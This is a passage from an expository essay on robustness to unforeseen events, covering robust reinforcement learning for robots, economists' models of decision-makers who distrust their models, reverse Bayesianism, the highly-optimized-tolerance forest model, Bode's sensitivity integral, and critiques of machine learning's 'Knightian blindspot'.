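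Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones under 220 kinds and strengths of disturbance. They trained each policy in its usual way, froze it, and scored it on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference results for each task. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest, and both groups got worse as the disturbances grew. They also applied several disturbances at once to two of the strongest methods. Both fell below half of their normal score, a larger drop than any of those disturbances caused alone.

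### The designer's list

In all of these experiments, people decided what would vary. A policy trained with many loads and floors learns to recognise its current load and floor. The objection is that it has had no training on kinds of change that its designers never thought of. On this view, domain randomisation expands the closed world, but designers still set its limits in advance.

The robot hand's memory fits this description. Akkaya and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial the predictions were no better than chance, but within ten seconds more than 80 per cent were right. For the cube's mass, only 50 to 60 per cent were right, perhaps because mass matters less when turning a face. The hand had learned to estimate useful quantities that were on its designers' list.

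Other results also show how much a robot's performance depends on which conditions are varied in training. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a four-legged robot trained with varied friction but no slopes fell in some of its trials on an incline. Training on slopes of up to 20 degrees helped. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares five things designers can vary when training robot arms. Varying the table height and camera position helped the robots most outside the simulator, while varying lighting, background and clutter helped mainly in combination with these.

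Designers also can't tell from the size of a change how much harm it will do. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions. It kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent when the images were blurred. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur but barely reduced performance.

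Some results go against the objection. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a method that varied only the simulator's physics also did best when the robot's actions arrived late. A method that trains policies against false sensor readings also did best when something interfered with the actions. Preparing for one disturbance can therefore help with another, although a method's purpose did not reliably predict where it would do well.

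Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, gave a four-legged robot a signal of disturbances that does not depend on a list of their causes. A simple model calculates the turning force that the robot's joints should need for their current movement, and subtracts the force that the controller commanded. The difference reflects whatever the model leaves out, such as a heavy load, a push or uneven ground. They trained this policy and its rivals on flat ground with the same ranges, including added loads of −1 to 3 kilograms. The policy with the signal coped better with heavier loads, unfamiliar terrain and sudden changes. It still learned how to respond to the signal from the variations in its training, but it could apply that response to causes absent from its training.

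The strongest evidence against the objection comes from *LocoFormer*, in which Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy could use many seconds of history, whereas earlier walking policies used a few hundred milliseconds. On ten commercial and research robots it had never controlled, it averaged 0.96 in simulation, where 1 means reaching the goal. Policies trained specially for each robot scored 0.99, and an older type of network with memory, trained on the same generated robots, scored 0.37. The policy scored 0.98 on a robot with two angled hip joints, although the generated two-legged robots had at most one.

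Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. After two or three seconds it walked on the other three legs, although the training had included no three-legged robots. They put another robot on stilts and cut off the lower legs of a third, which stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to move forwards by swinging its thighs further. The demonstrations had no success rates, so they show that such recoveries are possible but not how often they happen.

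The designers' choices still shaped these results. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that they had to design the family of robots by hand, which might be difficult for other skills. Every robot also had the same task, which was to follow a command to move. A locked knee was new, but its effects on balance may have resembled those of the unusual bodies in training, just as the effects of a railway strike look like an ordinary traffic jam to the delivery robot.

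Memory also helps only if the robot survives long enough to use it. Liu and colleagues had one robot try to walk on two legs without ankle motors, which leaves almost no time to correct a mistake. It fell on its first attempt. The policy kept that attempt in memory, and on the third attempt the robot walked steadily and withstood pushes.

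## Economists' models of a decision-maker who distrusts the model

What an agent learns from experience depends on which explanations it considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the possibilities that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time or 60 per cent of the time. The agent starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' rule. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 60 per cent, because heads are twice as likely under that model, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 790 to 1 in favour of 60 per cent, so the agent is nearly certain of a false model. It would pay almost 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth 50 cents.

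A simple check, which Bayes' rule does not include, would have raised doubts. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time gives about 60 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 50 heads is already rather low. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, hardly anyone would still believe that the probability of heads is 0.6.

### Where beliefs settle

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows how the beliefs of an agent with a fixed list of models change as data accumulate. Under certain conditions, they concentrate on a set of models that depends on the list, the agent's starting beliefs and the truth. This set contains only the true model if that model is on the list, but may contain several models if it isn't.

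Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that beliefs gather near the listed models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. To find the relative entropy for a coin toss, take the true probability of each result, divide it by the model's probability, take the logarithm, and average over the results that the true coin gives. For a fair coin and the 0.6 model, this is

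½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

For the 0.3 model it is about 0.087. The difference of 0.067 per toss adds up to about 6.7 over 100 tosses, and raising e to that power gives the odds of roughly 790 to 1.

Berk showed with an example that beliefs need not settle at all. This can happen when a coin is fair but the agent's only two models put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.7, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 100 tosses, one side is typically about ten ahead. If that side is heads, the agent favours 0.7 by about 4,800 to 1. Later, when tails are ten ahead, it favours 0.3 just as strongly. The lead in fair tossing keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent never stops switching between near-certainty in 0.7 and near-certainty in 0.3.

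Economists use agents with misspecified models to study people who act on mistaken beliefs. In Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto's *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the agent's actions affect what it observes, and sometimes those actions never settle.

### An opponent who distorts the model

The agent with the coin trusts its list completely. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent asked how someone should act who has one model and suspects that it is wrong. Their question arose because, under the usual assumption of rational expectations, the people inside an economic model know how their economy works, while the economists who build the model have doubts about it. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, note the standard defence that people would eventually notice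 any error in their beliefs. This defence assumes that people have an endless history to learn from. Anderson and colleagues gave them a limited history instead, which left them with the same doubts as the economists.

They adapted a method from control engineering. As in robust planning, the decision-maker imagines an opponent who makes the result as bad as possible. This opponent may replace the nominal model with any other, but pays a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between the two. If q is the nominal model and θ is the size of the penalty, the decision-maker values an action at

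min over p of [ average payoff under p + θ × relative entropy of p from q ]

and chooses the action with the highest value. A large θ makes distortions expensive, so it stands for somebody who mostly trusts the model.

Suppose the payoff x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and θ is 5. If the opponent moves the mean to m, the relative entropy is m²/2. The opponent therefore minimises m + 5m²/2, which is lowest at m = −0.2. The average payoff is then −0.2, the penalty adds 0.1, and the value is −0.1. The opponent may also change the shape of the distribution, but here no other change gives a lower value.

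In the worst case given in Christensen's *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2019), the opponent multiplies the probability of each payoff x by an amount proportional to e^(−x/θ), which makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely. In this example, a payoff near −2 becomes 46 per cent more likely and a payoff near 2 becomes 34 per cent less likely.

The value also equals −θ ln E[exp(−x/θ)], where E is the average under the nominal model. This exponential risk-sensitive criterion again gives −0.1. As in Osogami's result for planners, distrusting the model and disliking risk in this way lead to the same choices.

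The opponent's choice depends on what the decision-maker does. Suppose an asset pays 0.1 on average, again with a variance of 1, and a buyer who cares only about the average payoff can buy any amount of it. If she trusts the model, she should buy as much as she can. A robust buyer with a penalty of 5 expects the opponent to lower the mean by a fifth of the amount she holds. She buys half a unit, which brings the worst-case mean to zero.

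The worst-case model can show where a plan is fragile, because the opponent looks for weak points. Anderson and colleagues computed this model for households that save to smooth out changes in their income. Savings protect these households well against a short loss of income, so the opponent mainly distorted the part of income whose changes last for many years.

### How much fear is reasonable

The penalty of 5 was arbitrary, and a decision-maker with a low enough penalty would guard against almost any alternative model. To choose the penalty, Anderson and colleagues asked how easily a statistician could tell the worst-case model from the nominal one with the data available. The detection-error probability is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong model, if each was equally likely to have produced the data. It is 50 per cent if the models are identical and close to zero if they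 are very different.

In the example, the two models have means of 0 and −0.2. The statistician averages 100 observations and chooses the model with the closer mean, so the dividing line is −0.1. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the line is one standard deviation from either mean and the statistician chooses wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. If the decision-maker considers this error rate too high to dismiss the worst case, a penalty of 5 is reasonable.

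With more data, the same 16 per cent corresponds to a smaller distortion:

| Observations | Worst-case mean | Penalty | Value of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.4 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| 100 | −0.2 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 400 | −0.1 | 10 | −0.05 |

The table also shows how fear of a wrong model differs from dislike of risk, although the two lead to the same choices in any one setting. A person's taste for risk presumably stays the same when more data arrive, so the 5 would not change. A person who fears a wrong model has less to fear with more data, and so should raise the penalty.

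Anderson and colleagues applied this to a puzzle about share prices. In quarterly data, investors earn about 0.25 in extra return per unit of risk, much more than ordinary dislike of risk seems to explain. With 200 quarters of data, fear of misspecification could account for 0.12 while the statistician still mistook the worst-case model for the original about 20 per cent of the time. To account for 0.40, the worst-case model would have to be so different that the statistician would almost never make that mistake. They conclude that reasonable fear explains a substantial part of the premium but not all of it.

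The method still requires judgment, because no calculation can determine whether 16 per cent or 5 per cent is too uncertain. Anderson and colleagues also call their statistical problem too simple, because it compares only two models after a fixed amount of data.

Their decision-maker never tries to improve the model either. Telling the models apart would take so long, given how much she discounts the future, that she accepts the doubt as permanent. She protects herself only through her choice of action, like the robot that kept its range of jam probabilities however many jams it met.

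### A crash that has not happened yet

Suppose that the nominal model is right about ordinary draws, but that one draw in 1,000 lands near −1,000. These crashes lower the average draw by 1, five times as much as the opponent's shift of 0.2. A sample of 100 draws has a 90 per cent chance of including no crash, so a statistician who had to choose between the models with and without crashes would be wrong about 45 per cent of the time. If the decision-maker fears whatever the data cannot rule out, she should fear the crashes more than the shift.

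The opponent will never use the crash. A normal distribution gives a payoff of −1,000 a probability with more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 therefore produces a relative entropy of about 500, compared with 0.02 for the shift. At a penalty of 5 per unit of relative entropy, the opponent would incur a total penalty of 2,500 to lower the average payoff by 1.

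For gradual shifts like the change in the mean, Anderson and colleagues show that the smaller the relative entropy between two models, the harder they are to tell apart statistically. For sudden jumps, relative entropy can be large even when the models are hard to tell apart. Relative entropy averages the evidence against the nominal model, and a single crash would be such overwhelming evidence that it dominates the average, even though most samples of 100 contain no crash.

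The result depends heavily on whether the designer thought of the crash. If the nominal model gives it a chance of one in a million, the value of the payoff at a penalty of 5 falls from −0.1 to about −931, because the opponent can now make the crash nearly certain while incurring only a modest penalty. A statistician would recognise such an extreme worst case at once, so a decision-maker who used detection errors to set the penalty would choose a much higher one. This would give her some protection against the crash, but only because somebody had put it in the model.

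Anderson and colleagues restrict the opponent in a related way. In their models of smooth random movement, the opponent can change the average direction of the economy but not how much it fluctuates, because a continuous record would reveal a change in the fluctuations immediately. Where the nominal model includes jumps, the opponent can change how often they occur but cannot add a kind of jump that the nominal model lacks.

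If the nominal model gives an event zero probability, the opponent cannot use it, just as the delivery robot's CVaR could not account for the closed detour. For example, suppose a bet on a coin pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails, but loses 10 if the coin lands on its edge. If the nominal model allows only heads and tails, the value of the bet falls towards 0, the payoff for tails, as the opponent's penalty shrinks towards zero, but it never falls below 0.

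### Doubting every model on the list

A decision-maker often has several models and distrusts them all. A government choosing a climate policy, for example, may have a dozen climate models, none of them exactly right. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) distinguish ambiguity, which is not knowing which of the models is best, from fear of misspecification, which is the suspicion that none of them is correct. Ordinary robust methods with a fixed list of models deal only with ambiguity, since they assume that one of the listed models is correct.

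Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call the listed models "structured" because somebody has a scientific reason for each. All other probability distributions are "unstructured", and the decision-maker uses them only to guard against error. She values an action at

min over p of [ average payoff under p + smallest penalty from p to any listed model ]

where p can be any distribution at all. An unstructured model counts for less the further it is from the nearest listed one. If the penalty is infinite for everything off the list, she trusts the list and simply takes its worst member.

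If the normal payoff above has two listed models, with means 0 and −0.1, a decision-maker who worries only about ambiguity values it at −0.1, the worse of the two. If she also fears misspecification, with relative entropy and a penalty of 5, the opponent starts from the worse model and lowers its mean by another 0.2, to −0.3. Adding back the penalty term of 0.1 gives a value of −0.2, so each worry lowers the value by 0.1.

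They derive this formula from conditions on her preferences. One action clearly beats another if it does better under every listed model, after allowing for that model's errors. Often neither action does, and she still has to choose. A condition called caution then makes her take a sure payoff unless the uncertain action clearly beats it, which leads to the minimum in the formula.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' 2021 draft of the theory covered only the cautious formula. The 2025 version adds a formula without caution, in which the decision-maker weights the listed models by how much she believes in each. With equal weights, the payoff in the example is worth −0.15, halfway between the values obtained by starting from each model.

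Such weights are puzzling if she thinks every model is wrong, because they can't then be her beliefs that each model is true. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues suggest treating the weight on a model as her belief that it is the best approximation on the list. On this reading, the agent with the coin was justified in giving odds of 790 to 1 that 0.6 was closer to the truth than 0.3, but went wrong by betting as if the coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time.

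In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent similarly separate doubts about how much weight each model deserves from doubts about the models themselves. They argue that earlier conditions meant to justify their robust method actually described doubts about the weights.

### Does this fear reach unimagined events?

The minimum over every possible distribution still leaves out events that all the listed models exclude, because Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also require the decision-maker to be indifferent between two actions that give the same result with certainty under every listed model. If all her models of the coin exclude the edge, she must be indifferent between an ordinary bet on heads and the same bet with a loss of 10 if the coin lands on its edge. With one listed model, this condition puts an infinite penalty on any distribution that allows an event the model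 excludes.

Listing more models helps if at least one of them allows the event. Suppose a government has one climate model in which an ice sheet may collapse and another in which an ocean current may stop. It can plan for either disaster, even at a higher probability than the models give. But if neither model allows both in the same century, any probability distribution that does is infinitely far from each model. The government can then plan for both together only if somebody adds a model that allows it.

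Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that their theorem still holds without the indifference condition. The penalty can then be any measure of distance between distributions, including one like the Wasserstein distance, which can stay finite when a distribution gives probability to events the models exclude. With such a penalty, the decision-maker could prefer the ordinary bet to the one with the edge.

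Even in this form, the theory begins with a fixed set of states and a payoff for each action in each state. The edge has to be one of the states, with a payoff of −10, before any distribution can give it a probability. Fear of misspecification can therefore help a roulette player who knows about 00 and wrongly thinks this wheel lacks it, but not a player who has never heard of 00.

A defender could answer that the states can be amounts of money lost, which would cover unforeseen causes too, as the delivery robot's jams covered a railway strike. This works well for losses of a familiar size but less well for very large ones. The crash near −1,000 was on the scale, but the penalty still kept the opponent from using it.

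### When the list grows

Some decision theorists have studied how a person should revise her beliefs when she discovers a new possibility. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities she had already considered. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, the new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, but the old ones keep their relative odds.

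The rule works well for the roulette player who learns about 00. Nothing about the extra pocket makes 7 likelier than 8, so the 37 numbers she already knew should stay equally likely. If she thinks 00 is as likely as any other pocket, each of the 38 gets a probability of 1 in 38. The rule doesn't fix the probability of 00, though, so she has to judge that herself.

The gap matters more for the agent with the coin. If somebody suggests that the coin may be fair, reverse Bayesianism keeps the odds of 790 to 1 between 0.6 and 0.3 but doesn't determine how much belief to move to 0.5. To work that out, the agent has to go back to the tosses. Had it listed 0.5 at the start with the same weight as the others, the 100 tosses would have given odds of about 7.7 to 1 for 0.5 over 0.6.

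The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require keeping the old odds. In one of their counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working. He concludes that they are having an affair, and thinks it much less likely that they are merely good friends. Then somebody points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now reasonably lowers the odds of an affair relative to friendship, though he had already considered both possibilities.

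A defender of the rule can reply that the man did two things at once, becoming aware of the party and reconsidering what the visit was evidence for. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the two cannot be neatly separated, because a new possibility often changes how well the old ones explain what somebody has seen. Surprises that matter in practice often have this effect. For example, a planner who learns that a road can close may reconsider the late deliveries she had blamed on traffic.

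Another philosopher, Anna Mahtani, argues that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. In her view, a theory has to include the attitudes people already have towards things they are not yet aware of. The roulette player may be an example, since she had never heard of 00 but may already have been disposed to treat any pocket on the wheel like the rest.

These rules apply after somebody has described the new possibility, so they don't help anyone notice it. Karni and Vierø later tried to cover the period before the discovery as well. The decision-maker in their 2017 paper suspects that there are consequences she cannot yet describe. She assigns a probability to meeting one and a value to the unknown consequence itself, and an observer can infer both from her choices. This is an answer to the objection that nobody can put a payoff on "something else". A traveller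 with this suspicion might pay extra for a changeable ticket without being able to name anything that would make her change it. The extra amount would measure her unease about the unknown, but not whether the ticket will be useful when the terminal closes.

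## A model forest protected against the expected fires

Robust planning gives no guarantees about dangers outside the model, and optimising against the listed dangers may make the unlisted ones more harmful. For example, a traveller who spends all her spare money on a faster taxi cannot also buy a changeable ticket, so she is worse off if the terminal closes.

*Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) presents a simple model of this effect. The term describes systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned for high output despite a known hazard. Such systems are efficient and cope well with the dangers they were built for, but they are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated changes.

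### Sparks and firebreaks

The model is a forest on a square grid, where each site holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, and a map gives the probability that it lands on each site. A spark on an empty site does nothing. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. Leaving a site empty means one fewer tree, but the gap may stop a fire from spreading.

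If a forester plants trees at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until about 59 per cent of the sites are full. Around that point, the separate patches join into one that spans the grid, and planting more trees lowers the yield.

A designer who knows where sparks are likely to land can do much better. In a shorter account, Carlson and Doyle used a grid of 32 by 32 sites with most of the sparks near one corner. Their program added one tree at a time, always at the site that gave the best expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9. The firebreaks it left divided the forest into small patches where sparks were common and large patches where they were rare.

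They then report that if sparks fall evenly over a forest tuned to a concentrated pattern, the probability of a fire rises in proportion to its size, so the largest fires become the most common. An evenly scattered spark is likely to land in one of the large patches that the design left undivided. A random forest lacks this weakness because the sizes of its fires do not depend on where the sparks usually fall. The tuned forest is also sensitive to small flaws, since a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next patch.

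Although the tuned forest is hypersensitive, its fires under the expected sparks are much smaller than those in a forest with the same number of trees placed at random. Carlson and Doyle warn that their model is "at best remotely connected with forest management".

### Two regions

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, restated the problem as a trade-off between resources and losses, simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a forest has two regions, and the next fire starts in the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The forester has one unit of protection to divide between them, and the loss from a fire is 1 divided by the protection in its region.

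The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. Since √0.9 is three times √0.1, the first region gets 0.75 and the second 0.25. The expected loss is 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6, compared with 2.0 for an even split. If the probabilities swap, the optimised forest's expected loss rises to 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25 ≈ 3.7, while the even split's stays at 2.0.

The optimised split beats the even one as long as the first region's true probability is above 0.75, so it is still the better choice when the assumed probabilities are moderately wrong. But any uneven split does worse than the even one for some probabilities, because protection added to one region is taken from the other. A robust planner who allowed every possible pair of probabilities would choose the even split, which keeps the expected loss at 2.0 or less.

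The danger grows as the forester becomes more confident that the second region is safe:

| Believed chance that the fire starts in region two | Protection for region two | Expected loss if the belief is right | Loss if a fire starts there anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 101 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | no limit |

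The forecast improves with each row while the exposure gets worse. In a real forest the loss would stop growing once all the trees had burned, but a region thought never to burn would still get no protection.

These results are certain within the model, but they depend on the total amount of protection being fixed. When preparation for one danger also helps against another, as it sometimes did for robots trained in randomised simulations, the trade-off between them is weaker.

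### A more cautious forester

In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002), Newman, Girvan and Farmer found a formula for the ideal patch size in a continuous version of the forest. In two dimensions, a patch's area varies inversely with the two-thirds power of the spark probability, so a place with a tenth as many sparks gets a patch about 4.6 times as large. They argue that this design is dangerous even if the forester's map is perfect, because it allows disastrously large fires too often.

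They then made the forester averse to large losses. On a 128 by 128 grid, strong risk aversion lowered the mean yield from 0.904 to 0.900, and even stronger aversion lowered it to 0.888. But very large fires became much rarer, and fires that destroy everything disappeared.

Newman and colleagues conjecture that this caution would also help if the sparks moved or a firebreak had a gap, because the largest patches are smaller. They did not test this, but the two-region forest is consistent with it. A forester who minimises the average squared loss gives the regions about 0.68 and 0.32. Her expected loss is 1.64 instead of 1.6, but if the probabilities swap, it is 2.9 instead of 3.7. She still gives nothing to a region with zero probability.

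It is less clear how well the theory describes real fires. Doyle and Carlson report excellent agreement between their trade-off model and measured forest fires. Newman and colleagues point out that the grid forest predicts a much steeper fall in the number of large fires than the records show.

### The waterbed

Control engineering has a similar trade-off, proved as a theorem. Suppose a camera on a lorry sits on a motorised mount that measures the shaking and pushes against it. For each frequency of shaking, engineers define the sensitivity as the shaking that remains divided by the shaking without the correction. A sensitivity of 0.5 means the mount halves the shaking, and 2 means it doubles it.

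In the 1940s, the American engineer Hendrik Bode showed that a feedback system cannot have low sensitivity everywhere. If S is the sensitivity and ω the frequency, then under certain conditions

∫ ln |S(jω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where the mount reduces shaking and positive where it amplifies it, so reductions at some frequencies must be balanced by amplification at others. If the mount halves all shaking below 10 hertz, that band contributes 10 × ln 0.5 ≈ −6.9. If all the compensating +6.9 falls between 10 and 20 hertz, the mount doubles the shaking there on average. If it were spread over 100 hertz, the amplification would be only 7 per cent, but motors and sensors respond too slowly to use such a wide band. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another. *Bode's Sensitivity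 Integral Constraints* (2019) records another name, "conservation of sensitivity dirt", from the control engineer Gunter Stein.

Chen gives the conditions in *Principles of feedback design*. The sensitivity is S = 1/(1 + L), where L describes how strongly the system responds to a signal that travels once round the feedback loop. Both L and S must be rational functions, meaning ratios of polynomials, which restricts the theorem to linear systems. Both must also be stable, so the mount must settle with or without the feedback. The degree of L's denominator must exceed that of its numerator by at least two, so the response to very fast shaking dies away at least as the square of the frequency. If the difference is only one, the integral is negative and some of the reduction is not offset by amplification. If the system is unstable without feedback, like some fighter aircraft, the integral is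 positive and amplification outweighs reduction. Stein lectured on these limits in *Respect the Unstable* (1989).

The theorem covers every design that meets its conditions, optimised or not. It balances logarithms rather than damage, so a mount can work very well if nearly all the lorry's shaking is below 10 hertz. But if the owner then fits an engine that vibrates at 15 hertz, the picture may be worse off than with no mount. The theorem does not cover a loose bolt or a mount that hits the end of its travel, because the system is then no longer the linear one in the equations.

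Protection can also create new dangers by adding parts that can fail. *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) gives the example of a motorised Lego toy with sensors and software for avoiding obstacles. A small software bug could make it steer toward obstacles, which a toy without the control system would never do. The paper's medical examples include the immune system, which protects the body from parasites but can also attack the body itself.

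### Reinforcement learning and the unknown

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean roughly unknown unknowns. An agent is robust to this uncertainty if it can succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

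Lehman and colleagues argue that the field's formalisms rule out unforeseen situations by assumption. A Markov decision process fixes the states and probabilities in advance, and the usual objective is the highest average reward within it. Researchers generally assume that the agent will work in the same world it trained in. They also divide training into separate episodes, and the agent has no reason to consider effects beyond its time horizon. An agent that is optimal under these assumptions has no reason to keep a reserve for events outside them. Lehman and colleagues compare this with an aeroplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination. The lighter load helps slightly on a normal day, but extra fuel gives the pilot more options when something unexpected happens.

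Optimisation could therefore make an agent more brittle, because training rewards it for relying on the assumptions. Lehman and colleagues blame the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 partly on this mechanism. Lenders' models assumed that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and lenders optimised against those models as if the risk were contained. For neural networks, the claim is a conjecture that Lehman and colleagues support with examples and a diagram but no experiment. The forest model shows how such brittleness can arise, and Bode's theorem proves a version of it for linear feedback, but neither concerns a trained network.

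Other methods, such as meta-learning, train an agent to adapt to change, but a researcher still has to choose the tasks on which it learns to adapt. After enough training, the best an agent can do with a new task is to find out which familiar task it resembles and apply the solution it already knows. The robot arm does this when its first shove reveals whether the box weighs one or two kilograms, but it has never had to work out what to do with a box glued to the table.

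Lehman and colleagues object to robust reinforcement learning because the experimenter decides how the rewards, physics or sensor readings may vary. Random noise in these quantities is a poor substitute for something of a new kind, such as a new type of road user. Some classifiers can detect that an object belongs to no known category, but Lehman and colleagues note that detecting this does not determine how to respond. They give the example of a network that has learned to tell edible from deadly mushrooms by cap size and thickness. The network may classify an unknown species with a familiar combination of features as edible, while a sensible forager would leave it alone.

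Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Researchers collect problems, add others they think might arise, train one policy until it stops improving, and release it into a changing world. Evolution uses a different strategy, "diversify-and-filter", which Lehman and colleagues think machine learning could use too. It keeps producing varied organisms, each of which is in effect a bet on how to survive, and later events eliminate the bad bets. The organisms also create surprises for one another. Lehman and colleagues give the example of zebra mussels, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and spread rapidly in waters to which they had not adapted.

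### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, he wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

This view is hard to refute because it requires only that agents act "as if" they had done the calculation. Some pines have cones that release their seeds only after a fire. An economist could say that such a pine acts as if it had assigned a high probability to fires, and could describe every other adaptation in the same way. Lehman and colleagues invite this description by talking of bets themselves. The success of evolution is therefore not evidence against Friedman's view.

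Friedman's view describes choices but doesn't help anyone make them. Lehman and colleagues ask how a caveman with no concept of a computer could estimate the year somebody will invent graphics chips. Friedman could answer that the caveman could not conceive of such an event, but then his claim does not cover the events in dispute. Lehman and colleagues also complain that his view makes people at fault for failing to foresee everything, and that machine learning makes the experimenter at fault in the same way.

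Friedman's view has some value as practical advice, because a forester who gives every region at least a small probability will leave none of them unprotected. But the advice covers only the regions on her map, and those given a small probability get little protection.

### A moving target

Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the failures of current models are "a moving target" and that training larger models on more data has been very effective. Their examples from January 2025 include invented references and self-driving cars confused by traffic lights on the back of a trailer. Language-model agents have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks, so past failures cannot prove their argument.

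Whether the improvement counts against Lehman and colleagues depends on how it happened. Suppose a car's developers see it stop for the lights on the trailer, add such scenes to the training data, and release a corrected version. The car now handles trailers because its developers adapted it. If instead a larger network copes with an event that neither its designers nor its data had covered, ordinary training has produced some of the robustness that Lehman and colleagues think it lacks. Either could explain a rising score on known problems. Lehman and colleagues mention one partial exception, the ability of language models to pick up a task from the text they are given. They regard this as a form of meta-learning that emerged without being designed.

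Their view that scale alone will not be enough is therefore a conjecture, and they word it cautiously. A fair test would need surprises that the designers did not plan for and the training data did not contain. It would also have to count graceful failures as robust, since their definition does.

### Does evolution produce robustness?

The forest model can also test the claims about evolution. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) let 1,000 small forests compete. Each forest had two offspring per generation, and about half of the offspring had a single site changed from tree to empty or from empty to tree. The program then discarded every forest with a yield below 0.4 and, if more than 1,000 remained, kept only the 1,000 with the highest scores.

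The program scored half of the starting forests, called "hares", on the damage from one random spark per generation, and the other half, called "tortoises", on their average yield over all possible sparks. Sparks were common in the upper left corner and rare in the lower right. The tortoises evolved a firebreak near the lower right corner. The hares lost theirs because in most generations it only took up space that trees could use.

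For long periods the hares did better and filled almost all the places. Then a spark landed in the lower right and killed them. Hares persisted only because Zhou and colleagues had reserved 50 places for each type. The tortoises expanded into the empty space, but the hares soon recovered and pushed them back to their 50 places, where they stayed until the next rare spark.

This is evidence against the simple claim that evolution makes organisms robust. The hares evolved by variation and selection alone and became overspecialised forests. The tortoises were safe only because their score used the true probability of every spark, including the rare ones, which is information no real organism has.

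Another version of the experiment fits Lehman and colleagues' argument better. Zhou and colleagues removed the reserved places and set up several habitats with different patterns of sparks. Forests that evolved under even sparks became generalists, with firebreaks everywhere. In the habitat with concentrated sparks, specialists took over and eventually died out in a rare fire. Generalists that had migrated there then flourished, and in time they evolved into specialists too. The community survived because it contained different kinds of forest, although one kind after another perished. Lehman and colleagues likewise consider evolution as a whole the most robust, and think even a full-scale nuclear war would be unlikely to end it. The zebra mussel is weaker evidence, since people seldom hear of the species that die in the ballast tank instead of overrunning a lake.

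Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, largely agree with Lehman and colleagues. They describe two processes in adaptation, one that optimises for a known objective and one that generates novelty without any objective, and they think only the second can deal with unknown unknowns. They add that selection can work within a single lifetime. The immune system makes a huge variety of cells partly at random, then multiplies those that recognise an invader, so it can respond to a substance that neither the person nor any ancestor has met.

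Their disagreement is about agency. Evolution requires things that copy themselves with variations, and Hamidi and Deacon argue that a full theory of agents must explain how such copying began. They look for that explanation in the thermodynamics of the origin of life. This matters less for engineering, since a programmer can write the copying and the variation into the software. Their argument is also conceptual and offers no new test of whether agents built this way would handle surprises better.

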